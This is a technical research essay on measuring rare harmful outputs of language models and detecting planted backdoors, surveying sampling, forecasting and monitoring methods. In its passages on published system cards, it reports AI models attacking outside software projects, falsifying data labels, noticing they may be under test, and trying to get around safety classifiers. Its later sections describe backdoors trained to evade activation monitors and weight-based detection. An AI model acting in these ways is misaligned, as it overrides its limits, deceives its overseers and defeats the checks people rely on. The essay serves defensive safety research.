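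Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, removes this distinction by making every Q either 0 or 1. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses greedy decoding with its open-weight models to estimate how often artificially generated prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers, using a method much like multilevel splitting. Any prompt that triggers such an answer under greedy decoding does so every time, so the repeat-offense rate is 1 by construction. A test of this kind would find nothing wrong with model A.

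### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for testing whether models refuse such requests, without adding jailbreaks. For each request they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled ones, and a separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
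|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of these requests, Llama-3.1-8B had a small risk of answering harmfully that its greedy answer did not reveal. The requests with no harmful answer may also carry a risk too small to detect with 10,000 samples. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples, but to more requests above about a thousand samples per request.

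Counting requests with at least one harmful answer makes the result very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 7,400 harmless answers, those errors alone would produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. The result for Olmo-3-7B makes this explanation less likely, because the same judge could have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of its answers if the errors were spread evenly over the requests. The judge might still make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

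### Sampling from a less cautious version of the model

Running every prompt 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is the same model steered to misbehave more often, which means they shift its internal activations in a direction associated with the misbehavior.

Stronger steering produces harmful answers more often but also makes the importance weights more uneven. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token (the original model's probability divided by the proposal's), so small differences accumulate. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight for a 200-token answer has a standard deviation of 1.4. If that logarithm is roughly Gaussian, 1,000 such samples are about as informative as 135 equally weighted ones. Angell and colleagues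 reduce this loss by switching to the original model after the first few tokens, which makes every later ratio exactly 1. They also blend the two models' token probabilities, and they choose the steering strength, switching point and blend by testing many combinations on a tenth of the requests.

The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. For example, 500 samples can be enough to estimate a risk of about 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on small sets of harmless but leading questions. It saved the most samples where the behavior was rarest.

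The comparison is a weak test for risks below 10⁻⁴, because each reference estimate comes from only 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues left out requests whose reference estimate was zero. At a true risk of 10⁻⁵, about 90% of requests would drop out, and the reference estimate for each remaining one would be at least ten times too high. A disagreement in this range could therefore come from errors in the reference estimates.

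Under-coverage is also a danger. Steering that weakens refusals makes the harmful answers they normally prevent more common, but may not make a rare behavior with another cause any more common. Blending in the original model at every token guarantees that the proposal can produce any answer the original can, but this guarantee is weak for long answers. An equal blend can halve each token's probability, so a 100-token answer could in the worst case be 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely than under the original model, and the estimate would almost always omit it.

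### Rewording the prompt

A small risk for one prompt does not imply a small risk for its paraphrases. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the riskiest rewording. The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling from the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner.

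Such differences can dominate the average. If one wording in 26 has a risk of 0.19 and the others about 10⁻⁶, the average risk is 0.7%, but the repeat-offense rate is 19%. A tester who chose one of the other 25 wordings would probably see nothing in 10,000 runs.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related case in a much more capable model. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Unlike the paraphrases, this edit changed the meaning of the instructions, but testing only the stricter wording would have given a risk estimate of 0.4% instead of 12%.

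### Tilting whole completions

Dorman and colleagues measure rare completions without building a modified model. They study TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on children's stories, with a fixed 16-token opening about an animal in a forest. Each completion x has 100 tokens and a score φ(x), which is either a readability index that estimates the age needed to understand the text or the log-probability the model assigns to the completion. They reach extreme scores by sampling from tilted distributions proportional to the model's own probability times exp(λφ(x)), for positive and negative values of λ.

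They do this with a Markov chain:

1. Start with an ordinary completion.
2. Cut it at a random position and let the model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new completion with probability min(1, exp(λ(φ_new − φ_old))), and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat, gradually increasing the size of λ.

Because the model itself generates the new ending, its token probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The method therefore needs only completions and their scores, so it could work through a commercial model's ordinary interface.

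To recover the original distribution, Dorman and colleagues pool the samples from all the tilts and give each completion the weight

w(x) = 1 / Σ_k α_k exp(λ_k φ(x)) / Z(λ_k)

where α_k is the share of samples drawn at tilt λ_k. The denominator is how overrepresented the completion is in the pool. Suppose φ is a standard Gaussian and half the samples come from λ = 0 and half from λ = 2. A completion with a score of 4 is about 200 times too common in the pool and gets a weight of 0.005, while one with a score of 0 gets 1.76. The constants Z are unknown tilted averages, but the weighted samples also provide estimates of them. The method looks for values of Z that agree with the weights they produce, with Z(0) fixed at 1. This works only if neighboring tilts produce overlapping ranges of scores.

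Dorman and colleagues compared the tilted samples with 4.2 million ordinary completions. Both methods used about the same number of generated tokens, over 400 million per score. The ordinary sample cannot resolve probabilities much below one in 4.2 million (2.4 × 10⁻⁷), and many of its histogram bins in the tails are empty. The tilted samples fill those bins and reach probability densities several orders of magnitude lower. Both scores have strongly non-Gaussian distributions, with rare outcomes more likely than under a Gaussian.

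The 96% confidence intervals, which come from resampling whole chains, are much narrower in the tails than those for ordinary sampling, but they do not account for all the error. Doubling the length of the chains usually changed the estimates only slightly, but some changes in the far tails were nearly as large as the estimates. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail values are probably of the right order of magnitude.

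These results are for scores that change gradually, and a separate rare mode is harder to reach. In the running example, a tilt of 1.38 puts half the probability in the mode. But a chain that starts in the bulk and redraws the whole completion proposes one from the mode only once in a million steps, which is no better than ordinary sampling. After entering the mode, the chain would accept a typical move back with a probability of only about 10⁻⁶. Dorman and colleagues compare several chains to check for convergence, but this check can't detect a mode that all the chains have missed, because their results will still match.

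The chain can reach the mode if partial progress raises the score. For example, if the mode requires three unlikely tokens and each one raises the score, the chain can keep the first while it searches for the second. A 0/1 verdict doesn't reward partial progress, and Dorman and colleagues say that tilting on one does not work. They recommend using a graded score instead, such as a count of words that suggest an unsafe answer. For a rare reasoning path, somebody would need to know which intermediate steps to reward.

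### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues measure Q for a few hundred test prompts and use the largest values to forecast the largest Q among tens of thousands of new prompts. They convert each Q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln Q), which increases with Q. For high scores, they assume that the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is linear in ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extrapolate to higher scores.

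Under this law, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln Q for the riskiest prompt by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has Q = 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has Q = 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, so the factor is 0.75. The forecast for the riskiest prompt is then Q = 10⁻⁴·⁵ in 10,000 prompts, 10⁻³·⁴ in 100,000, and 10⁻²·⁵ (about 0.003) in a million.

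The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample tends toward one of three families. One of them, the Gumbel family, has this kind of tail. Jones and colleagues choose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, so the main support for it is how well it fits.

Their main test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They measured risk as the probability of one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal distribution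 fitted to all the test prompts. The forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time, and 86% when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 1.7 and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The log-normal baseline underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, and the Gumbel method in 34%. This supports fitting the tail separately, since the log-normal forecast depends only on the mean and variance of the scores. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues measured risks by repeatedly sampling answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. That experiment used 100 to 500 answers per prompt, so it could measure only fairly large risks.

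Angell and colleagues also used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst risk among the unseen 70%. If they split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had versions in both parts. They would then have been forecasting risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting it for new requests.

### A trigger that is missing from the test set

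Suppose the model in the forecasting example also has a backdoor, with a trigger that appears in one prompt per million and makes misbehavior certain. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9% chance of containing no trigger, in which case the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast of 0.003 are the same as without the backdoor. But a deployment of a million prompts has a 63% chance of including the trigger, and the highest risk is then 1.

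Extreme value theory does not prevent this error, because its result holds only for sufficiently large samples. If a mode has weight 10⁻⁶, the sample must contain well over a million prompts before the mode determines the maximum. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption that would be false if an attacker knew the trigger.

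The forecast could work if prompts that resemble the trigger are also riskier than usual. Suppose the trigger consists of three words, each of which appears independently in one prompt per hundred. About 30 of the 1,000 test prompts will contain at least one. If a single word raises Q, these prompts may have the highest scores, and the fitted line might show that something is wrong. If the backdoor responds only to the complete phrase, single words won't raise Q, and the fitted line won't reveal the backdoor in this way.

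The situation is much better for model A because every prompt has the same small risk, so a test set of any size includes prompts with that risk. The remaining problem is measuring a Q of 10⁻⁶, and importance sampling or tilting may make that possible.

### Rates that developers have published

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had it redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's internal use, with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 of these turns (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 73 turns (0.135%) by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be chance alone, but some of it could be due to a decline in detection, because the monitor judged the models' written reasoning and OpenAI reports that Astra's contains less incriminating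 information than Sol's.

The test samples only one new turn per task, so it can estimate E[Q] but not the repeat-offense rate, which is the chance that a flagged task would lead to misbehavior again. Running each of the 34 flagged tasks another hundred times would take 3,400 runs, about 6% as many as the original test. If about half of the new runs showed misbehavior, the problem would be concentrated in particular tasks that developers could study. The risk would be spread over many tasks if almost none of the new runs showed it.

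Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, came closer to measuring Q for a single prompt. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A test of 100 runs would have missed this behavior 84% of the time, but 100 runs were enough to detect it in GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate below about 1 in 7,000 with 95% confidence. Apollo warned that these low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, partly because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

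Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That upper limit is still a hundred times the one-in-a-million rate of models A and B.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the limits of replaying past conversations to forecast model behavior. Across about 1.3 million conversations, forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would be missing from a million-conversation test about 90% of the time.

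### Rare chains of thought

Apparently no one has published a measurement of how often a rare turn in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, leads to a harmful action. Angell and colleagues tested only models that don't write a chain of thought. They propose an extension for models that do, but do not test it. The steered model would generate both the reasoning and the answer, the judge would look only at the answer, and the weight would use the joint probability of the reasoning and the answer.

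Long chains are a serious problem for this proposal. With the same variation per token as before, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 10 for a chain of 10,000 tokens, so a single sample would usually dominate the estimate. Switching to the original model early in the chain would solve this, but only for harmful actions that depend on the chain's opening.

Once we have found a harmful chain, we can study it with less computation. Let Q(c, r) be the probability of a harmful action given the prompt c and the reasoning so far, r. Its average over the ways the reasoning could begin is Q(c), but it may differ greatly between chains. We could cut the harmful chain at several points and generate a hundred new continuations from each. If the share of continuations with a harmful action jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 1 after a particular sentence, a monitor could look for similar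 sentences in other chains. If the share stays near 0 until the action itself, the written reasoning gives little warning.

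## Testing the statistics on models with planted triggers

Planted backdoors let researchers test the more sensitive statistics on trained networks. They know which inputs trigger the behavior, so they can measure the mode's displacement and check whether a statistic reveals the mode. They can also train matching models without the backdoor and count how often the statistic raises a false alarm.

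### A test procedure

1. Train one group of models with the planted behavior and another without it, using different random seeds but otherwise similar data.
2. Run each planted model separately on ordinary inputs and on triggered inputs, and measure the displacement Δ.
3. Choose a mode weight p and calculate the statistic for a mixture of the two.
4. Compare the result with the same statistic in the clean models. If the threshold is the highest value among twenty clean models, a new clean model will exceed it about 5% of the time.
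5. Lower p until the planted models no longer exceed the threshold, then repeat with behaviors that have larger or smaller displacements.

The clean models need as much fine-tuning as the planted ones. Otherwise the statistic may detect only that somebody fine-tuned the model.

For the third step, the researchers can measure the k-th moment separately on ordinary and triggered inputs instead of waiting for rare events. The mixture's k-th moment is (1 − p) times the moment for ordinary inputs plus p times the moment for triggered ones, so they can calculate it for any p. In the running example, a thousand triggered runs are enough to estimate the mode's fourth moment to within about 1%.

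A cumulant of order k should stop distinguishing planted models from clean ones when the mode's weight p falls to about τ/Δᵏ, where τ is the cumulant's normal variation among clean models. With Δ = 10 and τ = 0.1 at every order, the variance would reveal modes down to a weight of 10⁻³, the fourth cumulant down to 10⁻⁵ and the sixth down to 10⁻⁷. But if the sixth cumulant varied by 10 among clean models, it would reveal modes only down to 10⁻⁵, the same limit as the fourth.

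This procedure tests the exact statistic. Anyone who plans to estimate the statistic from weights should then test that estimator on the same models, because truncation can hide a mode that the exact value reveals.

The mode weight differs from the poisoning rate, which is the share of training examples that contain the trigger. A model may need many poisoned examples to learn a backdoor, but after training, researchers can make the trigger as rare as they like in the test distribution. Published studies mostly report the poisoning rate.

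The tests also differ in the information they give the detector. Some detectors examine a data set that contains poisoned examples, some judge a triggered input when it arrives, and others have only the model and clean inputs. Success with poisoned data is not evidence that the same statistic would work without it.

### Poisoned examples in the data

Tran, Li and Mądry looked for poisoned images in the training data of image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They put a small mark on 250 or 500 images from another class and added them under one chosen label. Networks trained on this data classified ordinary images normally but usually gave that label to any image with the mark.

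To find the poisoned images, they took the activations of a late layer for all images with a given label, found the direction of greatest variance and removed the images farthest along it. In most runs, no more than ten poisoned images remained. After retraining, the mark had almost no effect.

In their measurements, the largest singular value of the centered activations revealed the poisoning much more clearly than the length of the mean activation vector. When they labeled marked planes as birds, the length of the mean rose only from 78.75 to 78.86, because the shift was almost perpendicular to the original mean, while the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613. If there were 500 poisoned images, the greatest variance rose from about 285 to 473, and the means of the clean and poisoned images were about 68 units apart, at least four standard deviations of the clean images. A group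 at the same distance that made up one millionth of the data would add only 0.005 to the variance.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method can separate the groups if their means are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned fraction. The required distance is 7.7 standard deviations when ε is 10% and about 2,450 when it is 10⁻⁶.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this method often fails when there are fewer poisoned images. With 125 poisoned images added to 5,000 clean ones, a one-pixel trigger worked 63% of the time. The method removed clean images as suspicious instead of the poisoned ones, so after retraining the trigger worked 83% of the time. The poisoned images differed from the clean ones in a direction where clean images vary little, so the direction of greatest variance reflected only ordinary differences between images.

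SPECTRE first keeps a limited number of leading directions. It estimates the clean images' mean and covariance with a method that resists outliers, then rescales the data so that the clean images have about the same variance in every direction. Finally, it ranks the images with a version of Dong and colleagues' score. In the one-pixel test, it removed 124 of the 125 poisoned images. With the ordinary covariance, which includes the poisoned images, it removed 51, and without rescaling it removed none.

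In the hardest of their main tests, Hayase and colleagues added 62 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, and SPECTRE removed all 62. However, the guarantee for its covariance estimator requires on the order of d²/ε² samples in d dimensions, which is more than they had. At ε = 10⁻⁶, it would require about 10¹² samples even in one dimension, ignoring constant factors.

Later work applies these ideas to text and code. *DUP* (2025) combines spectral signatures with the Mahalanobis distance to find poisoned examples for language models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on code models succeeded every time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. All these methods need a data set that contains examples of the mode.

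### A triggered input at run time

A monitor scores each input separately, so using one doesn't require knowing how common the trigger is. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares several monitors on language models with planted backdoors. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one (0.5 for random guessing).

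| Planted backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.956 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User's profession, inferred from a biography | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to evade activation monitors | 0.660 | 0.365 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The first three monitors look for unusual activations. The autoencoder scores how badly a second network reconstructs them, and TED uses their topological features. The Mahalanobis distance works well for a fixed tag but is almost useless when the model must infer the trigger from context, perhaps because the activations then shift only slightly compared with ordinary variation in the other dimensions.

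Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose functional attribution, which makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the altered model's loss in predicting the original output, for the new input and for a set of trusted inputs. The model processes ordinary inputs with many of the same mechanisms, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. It processes a triggered input with different mechanisms, so that input's loss correlates less with the others.

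This correlation is only a second-order statistic, but it works because it is taken over randomness in the weights rather than in the inputs, so it does not average the mode together with the bulk. It takes much more computation than the other monitors, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest reserving it for inputs that a faster monitor has already flagged. Neyman has proposed a related test, which would find the features that explain a model's good performance on trusted data, then check whether those features also predict its performance on a new input.

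Even a high AUROC can be too low to detect a rare mode reliably. If the scores of ordinary and triggered inputs were Gaussian with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.943 would correspond to means 2.2 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags one ordinary input in a million would then catch 0.6% of triggered inputs. With an AUROC of 0.992, it would catch 9%.

A known direction or feature can make a monitor simpler. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews tests in which linear probes, which score activations along one direction, detected with an AUROC above 0.99 that a backdoored model was about to misbehave. Some of these probes came from generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. According to the review, these results might not hold for a backdoor trained against a known probe or for a different family of models.

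In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters switch from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from controls with a near-perfect F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts found with the share of flagged prompts that are triggered. This score depends on the share of test prompts that are triggered. A detector that finds every triggered prompt and wrongly flags one ordinary prompt in a thousand has an F1 score of 0.9995 if half the prompts are triggered, but 0.002 if one in a million is.

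A trigger may not always move the activations somewhere unusual, as these results might suggest it does. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that triggers can make a model process harmful requests as if they were benign, which moves the triggered activations toward ordinary ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that a backdoor that works through a model's normal machinery could escape methods that look for abnormal activations. Tests of tracked statistics should therefore include such backdoors as well as fixed tags with a large Δ. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also points out that an unwanted mode doesn't need a codeword.

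### Only the model and clean inputs

Low-order cumulants fail when a developer has neither poisoned data nor a triggered input. The developer can then detect the backdoor only through a side effect on clean inputs or a trace in the weights.

*Beyond Passive Aggregation* (2026) uses a higher-order statistic, kurtosis, to look for a side effect of backdoors on clean inputs. In its setting, computers in a network train models together, and any of them may receive a malicious model from a neighbor. The defender runs each model on a clean batch and calculates the kurtosis of the activations across neurons for each input, whereas the earlier sections considered kurtosis across inputs. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons with roughly standard Gaussian activations. If a backdoor makes one neuron equal 10 on every input, the kurtosis rises from 3 to about 16. If the neuron takes that value only when the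 trigger is present, the kurtosis on clean inputs stays at 3.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a clean model for comparison:

1. Choose a public model that is presumed clean.
2. Fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model.
3. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure how far their activations differ.
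4. Give the prompts with the largest differences to a human auditor.

The matched model is trained on the suspect model's ordinary behavior but never on the trigger, so the two should differ when the trigger appears. Subtracting the matched model's activations also removes most of the ordinary variation between prompts. The difference is therefore a low-variance direction, in which even a small raw shift can be many standard deviations.

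In eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored on average 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, depending on the model. If an estimator could track this score, a mode of weight 10⁻⁶ at 205 standard deviations would add about 4% to the score's variance and 1,800 to its fourth cumulant. At 7 standard deviations, it would add only 0.002 to the fourth cumulant.

Haselhorst and colleagues needed the triggers to measure these displacements, but an auditor would not have them, so the method relies on prompts that resemble the trigger. One model misbehaved only when users expressed an obsession with a particular book series. Among 518 groups of test prompts, a group about the series scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7. In a Gaussian distribution, one or two of 518 groups would reach 2.7 by chance,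 so only the first score is strong evidence. Most of the groups covered ordinary topics, but the researchers deliberately included a few on topics close to the triggers.

Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect their method to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters when it is run on ordinary text, because no prompts are similar to such a string. They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. One version of this attack moved the group about the book series from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of triggered prompts and misfired on 8% of others. They conclude that hiding the backdoor weakens it. This does little to reduce the risk from a catastrophic behavior, since a trigger that works half the time only halves p. The misfires would help a tester more, because they make the behavior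 easier to find by sampling.

Other methods try to recover the trigger itself. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorized and looks for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found a working trigger in most of six models that wrote insecure code, but it may miss triggers that depend on context. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in a backdoored model of their own.

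*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a procedure that doesn't run the model. It often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first out of a vocabulary of 49,152, or 151,665 for the largest model tested. The researchers wrote the procedure down before applying it to new triggers and two new architectures, so they could not tune it to those cases. This is good evidence that weights can reveal a mode that appears in none of the samples. But the researchers showed that an attacker who knows the statistic the procedure uses can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor.

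### The fractions tested

The poisoned fractions in these studies are much larger than the mode weight in the running example.

| Method | Fraction tested | Compared with 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 250 or 500 poisoned images per 5,000 clean images of one label | 50,000 to 100,000 times larger |
| Robust whitening | 62 to 500 per 5,000 | 12,000 to 100,000 times larger |
| Functional attribution, image models | 0.1% to 10% poisoning rate | 1,000 to 100,000 times larger |
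| Activation matching | about 5% of fine-tuning examples, for the researchers' own backdoors | 50,000 times larger |

Only the first two rows give the mode's fraction of the data that the detector examined. The other two give its fraction of the data that trained the backdoor into the model, and the trigger could be far rarer in deployment.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues come closest to lowering the fraction step by step. They rate defenses of image models from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no net benefit. At a poisoning rate of 5%, their best monitor that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.93, against 0.83 for the best earlier method. At 0.1%, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the decline may come from the rating itself, which depends on how much a defense reduces the attack's success, because a weak attack leaves little to reduce. None of these experiments varies the trigger's frequency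 down to 10⁻⁶ while keeping the backdoor unchanged, as the test procedure above would.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Experiments can show that a detector works on certain backdoors, but not that it would work on every backdoor of a given rarity. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D and an original function f that returns 0 or 1.
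2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f at x* but differs from f with probability at most ε on inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which.

The defender can read the function's complete description, and both functions, f and f*, must come from an agreed class. If the attacker could pick the trigger, they could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender could do no better than guess.

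Here ε corresponds to the mode weight. With unlimited computing time, the defender can win with near certainty exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class.

The defender wins by relearning the function from about 1/(5ε) random inputs and predicting its answer on the suspicious input, then repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender reports a backdoor. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, each attempt uses 200,000 inputs and has at least an 80% chance of including none on which f and f* differ. The proof then gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning.

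A rarer mode is easier to detect in this game but harder to detect with cumulants. A sample that misses the mode gives a misleading estimate of p, but it also lets the defender relearn the function without the backdoor. Comparing the relearned function with the original is useful because the defender has the trigger and can run both on it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a billion parameters, ε would have to be well below 10⁻⁹, so the guarantee doesn't cover a mode of weight 10⁻⁶. The center argues that ordinary training would remove a more common mode if training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But it doubts that relearning would work against a deceptive model, because the trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning, and a newly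 trained model might become deceptive for the same reasons as the first.

### When computation prevents detection

The exact voting strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defense exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions. For logical circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, they prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even when f and f* differ on a single input. Their construction hides the change by obfuscating the circuit, so reading the circuit's description does not help the defender.

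Simpler functions can allow a very fast defense. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf with the answer. If the input bits are random, a leaf at depth k is reached with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the original tree and the tree with the planted trigger each have at most 1,000 leaves and differ on at most one input in a trillion. The depths of the leaves they reach on the trigger must then add up to at least 40, or the trees would differ too often. The original tree reaches a depth of 20 or more on at most 0.1% of random inputs, so the defender can flag any input that goes that deep. This defense relies on how the function reached its answer and uses no samples.

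A similar defense for logical formulas could check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample. His original and backdoored formulas take 20 input bits and differ on only one of the roughly one million possible inputs. Yet each gate of the backdoored formula receives every possible combination with probability at least 1/8, so no single gate does anything unusual, even on the trigger. If the formula is rewritten in an equivalent form, one part equals 1 on only two of the possible inputs, including the trigger. Whether a local statistic can reveal the mode therefore depends on how the computation is arranged, and a defender may have to rewrite the formula first.

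The game assumes that the defender sees the trigger, as a monitor might. Detection is even harder when the defender doesn't see it. The Alignment Research Center describes an earlier result in which an attacker plants a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect from the weights alone. No efficiently computable statistic of the weights, of any order, would reveal such a backdoor.

In the circuit construction, however, a defender with the attacker's secret key could find the trigger easily. The center therefore suggests studying versions of the game in which the defender can observe the attacker's computation, as an analogy for watching a model's training.
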